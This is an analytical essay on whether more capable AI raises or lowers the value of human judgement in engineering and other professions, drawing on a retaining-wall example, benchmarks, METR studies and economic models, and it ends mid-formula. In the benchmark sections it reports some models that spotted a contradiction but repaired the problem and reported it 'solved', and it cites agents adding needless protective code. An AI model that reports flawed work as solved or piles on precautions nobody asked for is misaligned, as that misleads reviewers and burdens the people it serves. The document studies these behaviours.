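# Whether more capable AI makes human judgement more or less important in engineering and the professions

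## The question and what "more important" can mean

Engineering judgement is the ability to reach a defensible technical decision when information is incomplete and the rules do not determine the answer. Doctors use a similar ability when a scan is ambiguous, and lawyers when they advise a client to settle. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do much of the analysis, diagnosis and drafting that these professions trained people to do. Practitioners, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether this makes human judgement more or less important, partly because "important" can mean several things.

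*What's the role of engineering judgement in the age of AI?* (Rustell, 2026) describes a geotechnical engineer (a specialist in soil and rock) reviewing an AI-generated design for a retaining wall. The calculations are correct, and the design passes every building code check. But after looking at the site photographs, she says that she does not like the ground. She has worked on London Clay for decades and remembers a similar site where an undocumented service trench had altered the drainage, so she asks for more boreholes. They reveal that the original investigation missed a perched water table, which is groundwater held above the main water table by a poorly draining layer.

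Water pushes on a wall as soil does. Suppose a wall 4 metres high holds back dry sandy soil that weighs 18 kilonewtons per cubic metre and has a friction angle of 30 degrees. By the standard textbook method, the soil pushes on each metre of the wall's length with a force of about 48 kilonewtons. If water fills the soil to the top and can't drain, the soil's push drops to about 27 kilonewtons because the water partly floats the grains. But the water adds about 78 kilonewtons, which brings the total to more than twice the dry figure. An engineer or a program that assumes the soil is dry can therefore do the calculation correctly and still produce a wall that falls over.

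Rustell uses the wall as an illustration and names no site or date. The example shows that a decision can depend on something outside the calculations, but not how often that happens. An engineer who distrusts the ground at ten sites and finds water at one has paid for nine sets of boreholes that found nothing. That may still be worthwhile, depending on what boreholes and collapsed walls cost.

### The two positions

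Rustell thinks that as AI improves, judgement matters as much as ever and understanding it matters more. Machines take over the searching, cross-referencing and calculating, and engineers get more time for the decisions that he thinks AI cannot make. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *What AI cannot teach us about engineering intelligence* makes a similar point, that "powerful tools require thoughtful users". The strongest form of the argument is that judgement becomes scarce relative to analysis when analysis is easy to get, and that each human decision now directs far more machine work than it used to, so a bad one does more damage.

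This argument has two versions, and progress in AI could weaken one more than the other. The first assumes that machines cannot exercise judgement. Blockley, an emeritus professor of civil engineering at Bristol, took this position in 2020, writing that engineers' practical wisdom could not be computerised in the foreseeable future. The second assumes only that machines improve faster at analysis than at judgement.

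The opposing position starts from track records. If a machine makes fewer mistakes than its human reviewer, and the reviewer cannot tell which of its answers are wrong, her corrections will spoil more right answers than they rescue. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, most of them on older and simpler systems. It found that when the machine was the stronger partner, people and machines together did worse on average than the machine alone. On this view, the engineer's unease about the ground is itself a prediction from the hundreds of sites she has seen, and a system could learn from the borehole logs and failure reports of many thousands.

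Both sides can cite the wall as evidence. Those who think judgement matters less can say that the engineer won because she had a memory and some photographs that nobody had given the AI system. Their opponents can reply that somebody had to know the photographs mattered.

### The steps of a professional decision

The dispute is easier to follow if we split the decision into parts. Someone has to frame the problem by deciding what the wall is for, what it must withstand, and which facts about the site to take as given. Someone has to predict, which economists use to mean filling in missing information, such as the strength of the soil or the chance of flooding. The remaining parts are choosing a design, checking that it is correct and fit for its purpose, and taking responsibility for it. Who does each part depends on how people use the AI system.

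| Step | AI as a tool | AI as an adviser | AI as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Person | Mostly the person | Person sets the goal; AI divides it into tasks |
| Predicting | Person, with calculations from AI | AI | AI |
| Choosing | Person | AI recommends, person decides | AI, within limits that a person sets |
| Checking | Person | Person, sometimes with AI | AI or other software, with a person looking at samples and exceptions |
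| Taking responsibility | Person or firm | Person or firm | Person or firm |

The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* lists uses that mostly belong under "tool": finding design codes and helping to build computer models of a structure and write reports. Rustell's engineer has an AI adviser that gives her a finished design, and she can accept it, change it or send someone out to drill.

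*Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI's account of work inside the company, describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to enlarge, pause or release a system. This arrangement includes human oversight, meaning that a person monitors an AI system's work and has the power to correct, reject or stop it. A person can have that power without being very good at checking the work.

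The columns describe ways of working, and the same model can be used in all three. The boundaries between them are not sharp. An engineer who approves every recommendation without reading it is using the model as an agent, even if the firm classifies it differently.

In Rustell's story, the error was in prediction, because the investigation got the groundwater wrong. The engineer caught it by reopening the framing, as she doubted whether the description of the site was good enough to design from. People use the word "judgement" for several of these steps. Margondai and colleagues distinguish two of its senses, setting preferences (knowing what to want) and being able to evaluate what one gets, and they expect only the second to weaken without practice. A claim that "judgement" is safe from AI, or doomed, may therefore hold for one row of the table but not another.

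### Four meanings of "more important"

Someone who says that human judgement is becoming more important may mean that each additional judgement is worth more than before, that the world needs more human judgement in total, that people determine a larger share of outcomes, or that law or morality requires a person to decide, whatever the effect on the result. Judgement can become more important in one of these senses and less important in another, as the example of the wall shows.

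Suppose a firm designs 100 walls a year, and each takes 40 hours of an engineer's time. One site in fifty has water that the investigation missed, and unless someone notices it, the wall will fail at a cost of £2 million. An experienced engineer who studies photographs of the site notices the water half the time. Doing the calculations by hand also makes her think about drainage, which catches half of the cases. Studying the photographs as well catches half of the rest, so it is worth 1/50 × 1/2 × 1/2 × £2 million, or £10,000 a wall.

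Now an AI system takes over the calculations and never mentions drainage. Checking the photographs becomes the only safeguard, and its value doubles. Later a better system compares photographs with old utility records and catches nine cases in ten without help. By then design is so cheap that the firm takes on 2,000 walls a year, at 4 hours each.

| Situation | Value of one look at the photographs | Engineers' hours in a year |
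|---|---|---|
| Calculations by hand, 100 walls | £10,000 | 4,000 |
| AI calculates, 100 walls | £20,000 | 400 |
| AI also studies photographs and records, 2,000 walls | £2,000 | 8,000 |

Between the first row and the second, the value of one more human judgement rises while the total amount of human judgement falls by nine-tenths. Between the second and the third, the value falls and the amount rises. The calculations assume that the person and the machine miss cases independently. The engineer's judgement is worth less than £2,000 if she tends to overlook the same sites as the machine, and a good deal more if she is good at exactly the sites it misses.

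Economists call something a complement if it gains value when another thing gets better or cheaper, and a substitute if it loses value. In the second row, the engineer's look at the ground is a complement to the AI system, and her hand calculation is a substitute for it. In the third row, her look at the ground has become a substitute too, because the AI system has improved at a different step while she has not changed. Whether judgement is a complement to AI therefore depends on which judgement and which improvement are meant.

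In the second and third situations, the AI system settles the thickness of the wall, the depth of its base and the layout of the steel on nearly every site. People therefore determine a smaller share of the design, even in the second situation, where the engineer's attention is most valuable. This average share hides how much the effect of her review varies, since it changes nothing on most sites but determines whether the wall stands on a few.

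A legal requirement for human judgement can hold however these quantities change. US engineering law, for example, requires a licensed engineer to have responsible charge, meaning direct control and personal supervision, of the work she seals. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of certain systems. If such a rule rests on who ought to answer for a collapse, or on a belief that some decisions belong to people, it needs no evidence that the person makes walls safer. But lawmakers often do expect a benefit. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 41 government policies on the oversight of algorithms, whose author concluded that people largely cannot do what the policies require of them. Where that is so, the law requires a person who is of little practical use.

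In much of the public argument, the two sides are talking about different things. An engineer who says that a trained eye has never been worth more is talking about the value of one more human judgement. A forecaster who says that machines will soon make most technical decisions is talking about the total amount of human judgement, or its share of all decisions. Both can be right. They disagree only about whether machines will also learn to notice what a trained engineer notices, which depends on what the systems can do.

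### What AI could do by December 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's model Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step of an argument. Two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day.

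Levent Alpöge and Claude led different steps of the decision-making, and software did the checking. In a letter reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he steered the pair to the right setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". The mathematician James Maynard, quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

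Results in software work are more uneven. OpenAI estimates in its second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) that its agents, working alone, complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeed at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run and at 25% of jobs writing the software that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that some of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the agents still struggle with research judgement and with planning experiments, and work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort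 to correct.

AI models' scores on professional work depend heavily on the test. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), published on 2 November, introduced a harder set covering eleven fields, including law, finance, chip design and hardware design. The best model scored 12% on it. Test designers choose how difficult to make their tasks, so neither score measures what fraction of an engineer's job a machine could do.

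Tests of this kind have another limit. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks with answers that are easy to verify, while at work it may be unclear what needs doing, or whether anyone did it well. A benchmark question about a retaining wall would normally state the ground conditions, but Rustell's engineer succeeded by doubting the stated conditions.

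Some evaluators have begun to test work of that looser sort. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) reports on tasks set by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. In one task, models designed new evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. The staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rates newer models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

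## What engineering judgement consists of and how much of it machines now do

Engineers often appeal to judgement but seldom define it. Since the 2019–20 accreditation cycle, the accrediting body for US engineering degrees has expected graduates to be able to use engineering judgement to draw conclusions. Yet Francis et al., in *Studies in Engineering Education*, note that teachers have few frameworks for developing or assessing it. *Integrating Engineering Judgment Instruction into a Design Course* (2026) describes research that began by establishing a consensus definition, because students had generally not been formally taught the subject.

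### What engineers mean by judgement

The philosopher Michael Davis argued in a 2012 paper, "A Plea for Judgment", that someone who knows everything an engineer knows but lacks judgement is useful like a reference book, but is not a competent engineer. STRUCTURE magazine's *The Intellectual Virtue of Engineering* connects his idea with phronesis, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom. Davis started from a definition of judgement as the ability to weigh evidence and reach a reasonable decision without following rules. He thought this was the best definition available but still unsatisfactory, because "without following rules" is a negative description that doesn't explain how judgement works. He also thought judgement included a disposition to use the ability, so on his view an engineer who could have spotted the problem but didn't look has shown poor judgement.

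Henry Petroski, a civil engineer who studied failures, wrote in *Design Paradigms* (1994) that engineers use judgement to decide which parts of a structure a model must represent, to tell which details matter, and to notice when an analysis is going wrong. The historian Eugene Ferguson argued in *Engineering and the Mind's Eye* (1992) that much of this thinking is visual, and that engineers picture how an object will behave in ways they can't fully put into words or equations. Steven Vick, a geotechnical engineer, treated judgement in *Degrees of Belief* (2002) as reasoning from incomplete evidence to a degree of confidence, which an engineer can state as a probability.

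The collapse of the Hartford Civic Center roof in Connecticut in January 1978 shows what Petroski had in mind. The roof fell under snow a few hours after thousands of people had watched a basketball game beneath it. Its designers had relied on a computer analysis. During construction, workers measured the roof sagging about twice as far as the analysis predicted, but the engineers did not treat this as a warning. The computer's arithmetic was correct, but investigators later found that the model had assumed bracing that the real connections did not provide.

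Judgement differs from calculation, which starts only after somebody has decided what to calculate. It also differs from code compliance, because more than one design can comply. In Rustell's example, an engineer choosing between two foundations that both meet the code considers how easy each is to build, what the contractor can manage, how much is unknown about the ground, and which choice she could defend afterwards.

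Intuition is harder to separate from judgement. Rustell describes the geotechnical engineer's dislike of the ground as an instinct, and then writes that the instinct is engineering judgement. It seems more useful to call her unease an intuition and to reserve "judgement" for deciding whether it justified redesigning the wall, paying for boreholes or doing nothing. Vick's approach gives a way to check such decisions. If she puts the chance of hidden water at 20% on each of fifty sites, about ten of them should turn out to have it. We can score a machine's probabilities in the same way. Estimating these probabilities is the part of judgement that economists call prediction.

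### Tacit knowledge and why it seemed to limit automation

The pictures that Ferguson says engineers can't put into words are an example of tacit knowledge, a term from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". We can pick out a friend's face among a thousand others, for instance, but we can't explain how we do it.

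For decades, experts' inability to state the rules they followed looked like a barrier to automation, because a programmer had to write down the rules for a task before a computer could do it. In 2014 the economist David Autor named this problem "Polanyi's paradox" and used it to explain why computers had taken over bookkeeping sooner than jobs that call for flexibility and common sense.

Machine learning removed the need for stated rules. A system can learn to recognise faces from labelled photographs even though nobody has written down how to do it. In *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach to a decision that they say requires expert judgement. Engineers who estimate the probability that a structure will fail can use a quick approximation, plain random sampling, or more advanced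 sampling for very rare failures. The best choice depends partly on that probability, which they don't yet know. Jeon and colleagues created 150 problems, solved each one with every method, and labelled it with the method that would have been suitable. They then trained a language model to predict the label from the problem statement alone. No expert had to explain how to choose, but people had to decide what "suitable" meant, and they accepted the quick approximation when it came within 5% of the reference result.

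Whether a machine can learn what an expert knows now depends less on whether the knowledge is tacit than on whether it leaves a record. Radiologists have produced millions of scans with diagnoses attached, but a site engineer who senses that a particular contractor cuts corners may write one line about it in a site diary, or nothing.

### Rustell's four reasons

Rustell gives four reasons why AI cannot stand in for engineering judgement. Set out as premises, they are:

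1. AI systems perform well on problems that resemble their training data, whereas engineering projects often combine familiar elements in unfamiliar ways, such as a standard bridge on unusual ground.
2. AI systems can solve a clearly defined problem, but they cannot decide what the real problem is.
3. Engineering decisions trade off competing interests, such as cost against safety margin, and AI has no values with which to weigh them.
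4. Experienced engineers know how people actually build things, how contractors behave and what goes wrong in practice, and AI lacks this common sense.

He adds that these limits come from the nature of the task and not from immature technology. That makes the argument much stronger and also easier to refute, because one clear success by a machine counts heavily against a permanent limit, while a failure by this year's models gives it little support. The premise about values is different because it concerns who decides what risk is acceptable, and people might still object to a very capable machine making that decision for others. The other three premises are claims about ability, and recent tests bear on all of them.

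### Unfamiliar problems

In mathematics, the premise about new situations no longer holds. Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and Claude had no earlier proof to learn from. Mathematicians state their problems exactly, though, so an engineer might reasonably ask for evidence from work closer to engineering.

In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote problems that combine two kinds of mechanical behaviour which textbooks usually treat separately. In one, the middle support of a two-span steel beam has sunk and the beam has begun to bend permanently. In another, a spinning turbine disk has started to deform at its centre. These problems closely resemble Rustell's familiar elements in unfamiliar combinations. The textbook shortcut for each type gets at least one of the required answers wrong by more than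 10%, so a model that merely recognised the nearest standard problem would fail. Yang and Wang calculated every answer by two independent methods.

They gave 25 of these problems to 14 models. Seven models solved between 22 and 25 of them, while Anthropic's older Claude Sonnet 5 solved 13 and two weaker models solved none. Most wrong answers from models in the middle of the range were recognisable textbook shortcuts, the failure Rustell predicted, but stronger models have largely stopped taking these shortcuts.

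This is good evidence against a permanent limit, though it comes from a small set of problems. Rustell could still reply that an engineer designing a bridge on unusual ground isn't given all the dimensions and soil properties at the start. His premise about novelty would then depend on his premise about defining the problem.

### Problems with a false statement in them

Yang and Wang also tested part of that premise. They wrote 30 pairs of problems, each with a sound version and a version made impossible by a single change. They gave no warning that anything might be wrong, but required each reply to end with "solved" or "cannot solve".

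In one pair, a beam 7.8 metres long rests on a bed that can push up on it but can't pull it down. Two heavy loads towards the right make the left end lift by 3.49 millimetres. The sound version includes a gauge reading that agrees with this, while the gauge in the impossible version shows the left end moving down by 2.84 millimetres.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reported that it could not solve the problem and explained the contradiction. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 also pointed out the contradiction, but then ignored the gauge, calculated the lift and marked the problem "solved". Sonnet 5 took the reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down. The small model Haiku 4.5 used the false reading in its calculation.

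Three models, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected all 30 impossible problems. Fable 5.1 and two other recent Anthropic models each rejected between 23 and 28. Together, these three failed to reject a problem 12 times, though all 12 replies mentioned the flaw. In 11 of them, the model repaired the problem and answered the repaired version. An engineer who read the whole reply would learn of the flaw, but a program that collected only the final status would record a success.

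The same three models did worse on a set of simpler problems, where they failed to reject 23 of 60 impossible statements, and 12 of those 23 replies did not state the flaw. Models that solved more problems did not always reject more impossible ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 16 of the 25 hard problems and rejected 28 of the 30 impossible ones, while Anthropic's Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected only 7. When Yang and Wang let four models answer "flawed" and asked them to name the defect, three rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the sound ones.

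Fable 5.1's reply to the beam problem is worth revisiting because the engineers at Hartford ignored the gauge. On a real site, a measurement that contradicts the analysis may mean that the gauge is broken or that the analysis describes the wrong structure, and somebody has to find out which. "Cannot solve" is a better answer than a confident number, but it leaves that work still to be done.

*StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces StructureClaw-Bench, a set of 150 structural-analysis scenarios, 50 of which contain missing information, conflicting requirements or another reason not to proceed. Averaged over nine models, the AI agents asked for clarification in 96% of the cases that called for it and held back from running an analysis in 98% of the cases where they should have. They handled 83% of these scenarios correctly from beginning to end. The most common first failure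 was losing track of what the request meant as the conversation went on.

Current systems can often tell that a problem is badly posed, which we would not expect from Rustell's premise. But in these tests the flaw appears in the text as a contradiction or a gap, whereas the paperwork for the retaining wall was complete and consistent but wrong about the water. METR's task of designing new AI evaluations is closer to deciding what the real question is, and the newer models are only borderline at it.

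### Drawings and structural models

Most engineering work is routine, such as adapting an existing design to new dimensions, keeping dozens of drawings consistent and turning a client's request into a model that software can analyse. Two 2026 benchmarks test AI on this work and show fairly precisely where it fails.

*CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used real bridge and tunnel drawings and the designers' original computer files. It tested seven models, three from OpenAI and four open ones, on reading drawings, rebuilding an editable file from a printed page, and producing a new sheet. In the 19 tasks that required a new sheet, each model received an existing sheet, prints of the rest of the set and some changed dimensions, and had to produce the sheet that the designers had drawn for those dimensions.

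Changing one dimension affects many others, so an early mistake spreads through everything that depends on it. If a slab with a steel bar every 25 centimetres is widened from 325 to 350 centimetres, it needs one more bar in one direction and longer bars in the other, and the total weight of steel in the schedule goes up.

GPT-6 Astra wrote 48% of the changed values correctly, and the slightly newer GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 49%. Zheng and colleagues also scored an unchanged copy of the existing sheet, which got 6 points more than GPT-6 Astra's sheets and 9 points more than GPT-6.1 Sol's. This shows that the models' edits damaged more than they fixed. A client would have no use for the unchanged copy, though, and the comparison slightly favours it because most of a sheet stays the same and the copy gets credit for all of that.

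One task involved redesigning the concrete cap on a bridge's end support. The designers made the cap wider and skewed, and lengthened a main bar from 3,430 to 5,042 millimetres. GPT-6 Astra kept the cap rectangular. It got three types of bar right, left one unchanged that should have changed, and made another 7,902 millimetres long instead of 8,712. A contractor who ordered steel from its sheet would receive bars of that last type 81 centimetres too short.

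The models generally identified which values had to change, since the two best removed more than 80% of the old ones, but they failed to work out the new ones. This complicates a simple division of labour between machine and engineer, because Rustell lists cross-referencing and consistency checks among the tasks that AI does faster and more comprehensively than people. On these drawings, the models fell short at that routine work, which he would not call judgement.

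The other hundred scenarios in StructureClaw-Bench ask an agent to build a structural model, analyse it and write a report. Half start from a clear written request and half from an image or drawing file. A run counts as a success only if every required step is right. When Qin and colleagues gave agents the written requests with only general guidance, the agents produced a structural model in 87% of runs, but the model matched the reference structure in just 25% of runs, and 22% of runs succeeded. With specialised guidance for each type of structure and automatic checks along the way, success rose to 83%.

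| Task | Result | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about drawings | 93–95% (GPT-6 Astra) | Zheng and colleagues |
| Redraw a printed page | 91 out of 100 (GPT-6 Astra) | Zheng and colleagues |
| Redraw the lines and sort them by function, such as reinforcement or outline | 60 out of 100 (GPT-6 Astra) | Zheng and colleagues |
| Work out the values that a design change affects | 48% (GPT-6 Astra) | Zheng and colleagues |
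| Complete an analysis from a written request | 83% with specialised guidance, 22% without (average of nine models) | Qin and colleagues |
| Complete an analysis from an image or drawing file | 53% (average of six setups) | Qin and colleagues |

The 61-point gain from specialised guidance came without any change to the models. Engineers had written down part of what they know about steel frames, trusses and portal frames, and the agents could use it. The two setups differed in several ways at once, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the written knowledge and how much from the checks. Reliability also remains a problem, since even with the guidance only 67% of the combinations of model and scenario succeeded in all three attempts. Qin and colleagues tested models such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken.

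Work that moves between several programs is harder still. *EngiWorld* (2026) tested seven models on 1,301 tasks in 26 professional engineering applications. The best model scored 44.7 out of 100, and only 3.6% of runs on tasks that needed more than one application succeeded. These low scores may reflect trouble with menus and file formats as much as weak engineering.

### Knowing how things are built

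Rustell's premise about common sense is hard to test because nobody has a benchmark for how contractors behave. Researchers have tested the simpler question of whether the designs that AI systems produce could stand up and be built at all.

In *MineCEraft* (2026), agents that built structures in the video game Minecraft got shapes and sizes wrong and produced unstable constructions. Building in Minecraft is very different from real construction. *Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real construction, with designs for real and realistic buildings under the earthquake and wind codes of several countries. The study used cheaper models from DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Zhipu (GLM) and Moonshot (Kimi), so its results may understate what the strongest systems can do.

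They also checked whether designs were buildable, using one rule of proportion: a beam's clear span must be at least four times its depth. If columns stand 7 metres apart from centre to centre and are 1 metre thick, the clear span is 6 metres, which is five times the depth of a 1.2-metre beam. If a system makes the columns 2.5 metres thick to stiffen the building, the clear span shrinks to 4.5 metres, which is less than four times the depth. On a reference set of 59 buildings, 43% to 72% of the designs that otherwise met the code requirements broke this rule, depending on the system.

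An experienced structural engineer would probably notice such stubby beams at a glance, so the failure resembles the gap in common sense that Rustell describes. Making the beams shallower could repair 123 of the 126 violations in Jiang and colleagues' own system. When they built that correction into the program, the share of designs that passed every check rose from 36% to 45%. Once somebody has noticed a piece of common sense and written it down, a machine can apply it every time. The engineer is still needed for whatever nobody has written down yet, and we have no good estimate of how much that is.

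In several of these systems, a language model proposes a design, and ordinary engineering software calculates how it behaves and determines whether it passes. In the system that Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) built, the software returns each violation with its size and an instruction, for example that a beam sags 21% too far and needs a deeper section. Over 44 cases, this raised compliance with the code from 57% to 99%. When Jiang and colleagues used a language model instead of the software to check designs, 58% of the designs it accepted broke the code. With a stronger model, the figure was still 57%.

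That last result is weaker evidence about machine judgement than it seems, because the language model saw the design and the code limits but none of the calculated forces or movements. A human engineer who had to approve tall buildings on those terms would also make mistakes. The experiments do show that calculation and code compliance, the two activities engineers have always distinguished from judgement, are now largely automatic for well-described structures when the right software is attached. Jeon and colleagues' program, which uses a conventional solver for all calculations, stops at up to four points for a person to supply missing information, approve the type of method, choose among the advanced methods if one is needed, and decide whether to refine the result.

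### What is left of software engineering

Software engineers faced these questions earlier, because AI systems could write code before they could design foundations. The best-known early evidence, now mainly of historical interest, is a trial METR ran between February and June 2025. METR asked 16 experienced developers to list real tasks from projects they had worked on for years, and randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* reports that the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, and afterwards the developers still believed it had made them 20% faster.

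Developers in the original trial mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models that are now many generations old. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for newly recruited developers was 4% less time.

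METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and those were probably the tasks where AI helped most. One participant avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20.

METR has since turned to other methods. In its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-times speed-up from a better model alone. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR, in a separate investigation at Anthropic,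 concluded that AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, and attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

None of these studies measures judgement directly. Faster coding can also create a backlog elsewhere. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that code review limited the gains from AI agents across 718 firms. We have to rely largely on practitioners' accounts to learn which parts of the job remain with people. We should treat those accounts with some care, because the developers in the 2025 trial were badly wrong about their own work.

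In *You have to beat the models at something*, Goedecke (2026) writes that he now rarely sees AI agents make simple logical errors. The mistakes he does see are like those of a clever engineer on their first day. Some are due to ignorance, such as rewriting a function that already exists elsewhere in the company's code. Others are due to excessive caution, such as adding three layers of protection around a value that never changes. Someone who knows the system well can decide that a risk is acceptable and avoid thousands of lines of code.

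Goedecke calls this deep familiarity, and he adds that rejecting agents' unnecessary precautions takes some courage, because agents give persuasive arguments for them. He doubts that a second AI agent can do the reviewing, since it would lack the same knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes. His account fits the early METR trial, in which developers who knew their projects intimately got no benefit from tools that lacked that knowledge. It also fits the retaining wall example, where the engineer knew about an old service trench.

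The other skill on his list is technical communication. Developers can train a model on mathematics or code by generating problems and marking the answers automatically, but they can't mark writing that way. He thinks AI companies have also put capability first, and that newer models have become worse at explaining themselves as they have improved at solving problems.

Paxton (2026), in *What Remains of Software Engineering*, divides the work differently, into execution, judgement and taste. He uses "judgement" more narrowly than engineers usually do, to mean choosing which problems are worth solving and formulating them. Taste is knowing whether the result is good. He expects agents to take over execution completely, but thinks they still need help with judgement and struggle badly with taste. He gives an explanation similar to Goedecke's, that training works best on problems with clear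 objectives, which most real problems lack.

Both writers hedge about how long this will last. Paxton allows that AI may learn to handle badly defined problems. Goedecke says that at the start of 2026 his list of things AI could not do included making working changes to a large codebase, and that by August he had to remove it. He therefore advises against retreating into a harder technical speciality. He chose familiarity and communication because models had improved at them slowly or not at all, and because he could see a structural reason for this. For familiarity, the reason is that an agent does not keep learning about a system as an employee does, or hold all of it in view at once. He expects that advantage to disappear if somebody solves either problem.

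## The economic argument that cheaper prediction makes judgement more valuable

Paxton thinks software agents still need people to choose the problems worth solving. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, had already built a general argument on a similar idea. Their book *Prediction Machines* (2018) and chapter "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity" (2019) describe AI as a fall in the price of prediction. When something gets cheaper, its complements gain value, as petrol stations did when cars became cheap. Judgement, which they define as knowing how good or bad each outcome of a decision would be, complements prediction because a prediction alone doesn't determine what to do. Cheaper prediction should therefore make judgement more valuable.

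In the retaining wall example, one site in fifty has hidden water, and a wall that fails costs £2 million. If extra drainage costs £30,000 a site and prevents the failure, an engineer who can't tell which sites are wet should install it everywhere, because leaving it out costs £40,000 a site on average. A perfect prediction lets her install it only where there is water, which cuts her average cost from £30,000 to £600. She saves that £29,400 only if she can weigh the cost of drainage against the cost of a collapse, because an engineer who installs drainage whatever the prediction gains nothing from having it.

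The argument assumes that the machine supplies the prediction and a person the judgement. In this example the judgement is a comparison of two costs, and a system with access to a firm's accounts could probably estimate both.

### Seeing what is worth doing

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) later split judgement into two abilities in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*. Opportunity judgement is seeing which problems or improvements are worth working on, and payoff judgement is recognising which action is best once the facts are known. The title refers to Steve Jobs, who compared the computer to a bicycle because it lets people go further with less effort.

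Their model of opportunity judgement follows a designer who improves a product in rounds. In each round she spots a possible improvement with probability γ. If she spots one, she carries it out, gains a net benefit M (the value of the improvement minus the cost of her effort), and starts another round. She stops the first time she spots no improvement.

Let V be the value she can expect from the whole process. With probability γ she gains M and is back where she started, with V still ahead of her. Otherwise she gets nothing. So:

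V = γ(M + V)

Moving γV to the left-hand side gives (1 − γ)V = γM, and therefore:

V = γM / (1 − γ)

She can expect to make γ/(1 − γ) improvements, which is one when γ is 0.5 and four when γ is 0.8.

A tool such as computer-aided design raises M. The designer puts in less effort and is better off, since she would have gained even at her old level of effort. If the tool raises M from 4 to 6, V rises from 4 to 6 for a designer with γ = 0.5 and from 16 to 24 for one with γ = 0.8. The better designer's advantage grows from 12 to 18, which makes opportunity judgement a complement to the tool.

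However, both designers gained 50%, so one still produces four times as much value as the other. The formula supports the claim that good opportunity judgement has become more valuable, but not that it accounts for a larger share of the result.

Agrawal and colleagues also assume that the tool leaves γ unchanged, so it helps the designer carry out improvements but never suggests any. Current AI systems do suggest improvements. Under the formula, the effect of those suggestions depends on whether the AI and the designer find the same improvements.

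| Situation | V at γ = 0.5 | V at γ = 0.8 | Extra value of the better designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool (M = 4) | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| Tool helps carry out improvements (M = 6) | 6 | 24 | 18 |
| Tool also spots something in 60% of the rounds where the designer does not | 24 | 69 | 45 |
| Tool spots exactly what the better designer would | 24 | 24 | 0 |

In the third row, the tool raises the designers' chances in each round to 0.8 and 0.92, and the better designer becomes far more valuable because every extra round gives her another opportunity to contribute. The figure of 69 is surely too high, because it assumes that good ideas never run out. In their more general model, Agrawal and colleagues let γ decline from round to round. In the last row, the tool makes the better designer's skill worthless even though it is no better than she is.

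### Knowing which action is best

Payoff judgement is less reliably a complement. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate it with a doctor who diagnoses a patient and then has to choose a treatment. Let p be the chance that the diagnosis is right and α the chance that the doctor knows what to do about it. If a correct treatment is worth Δ and the doctor's effort costs c, the net benefit is:

M = pαΔ − c

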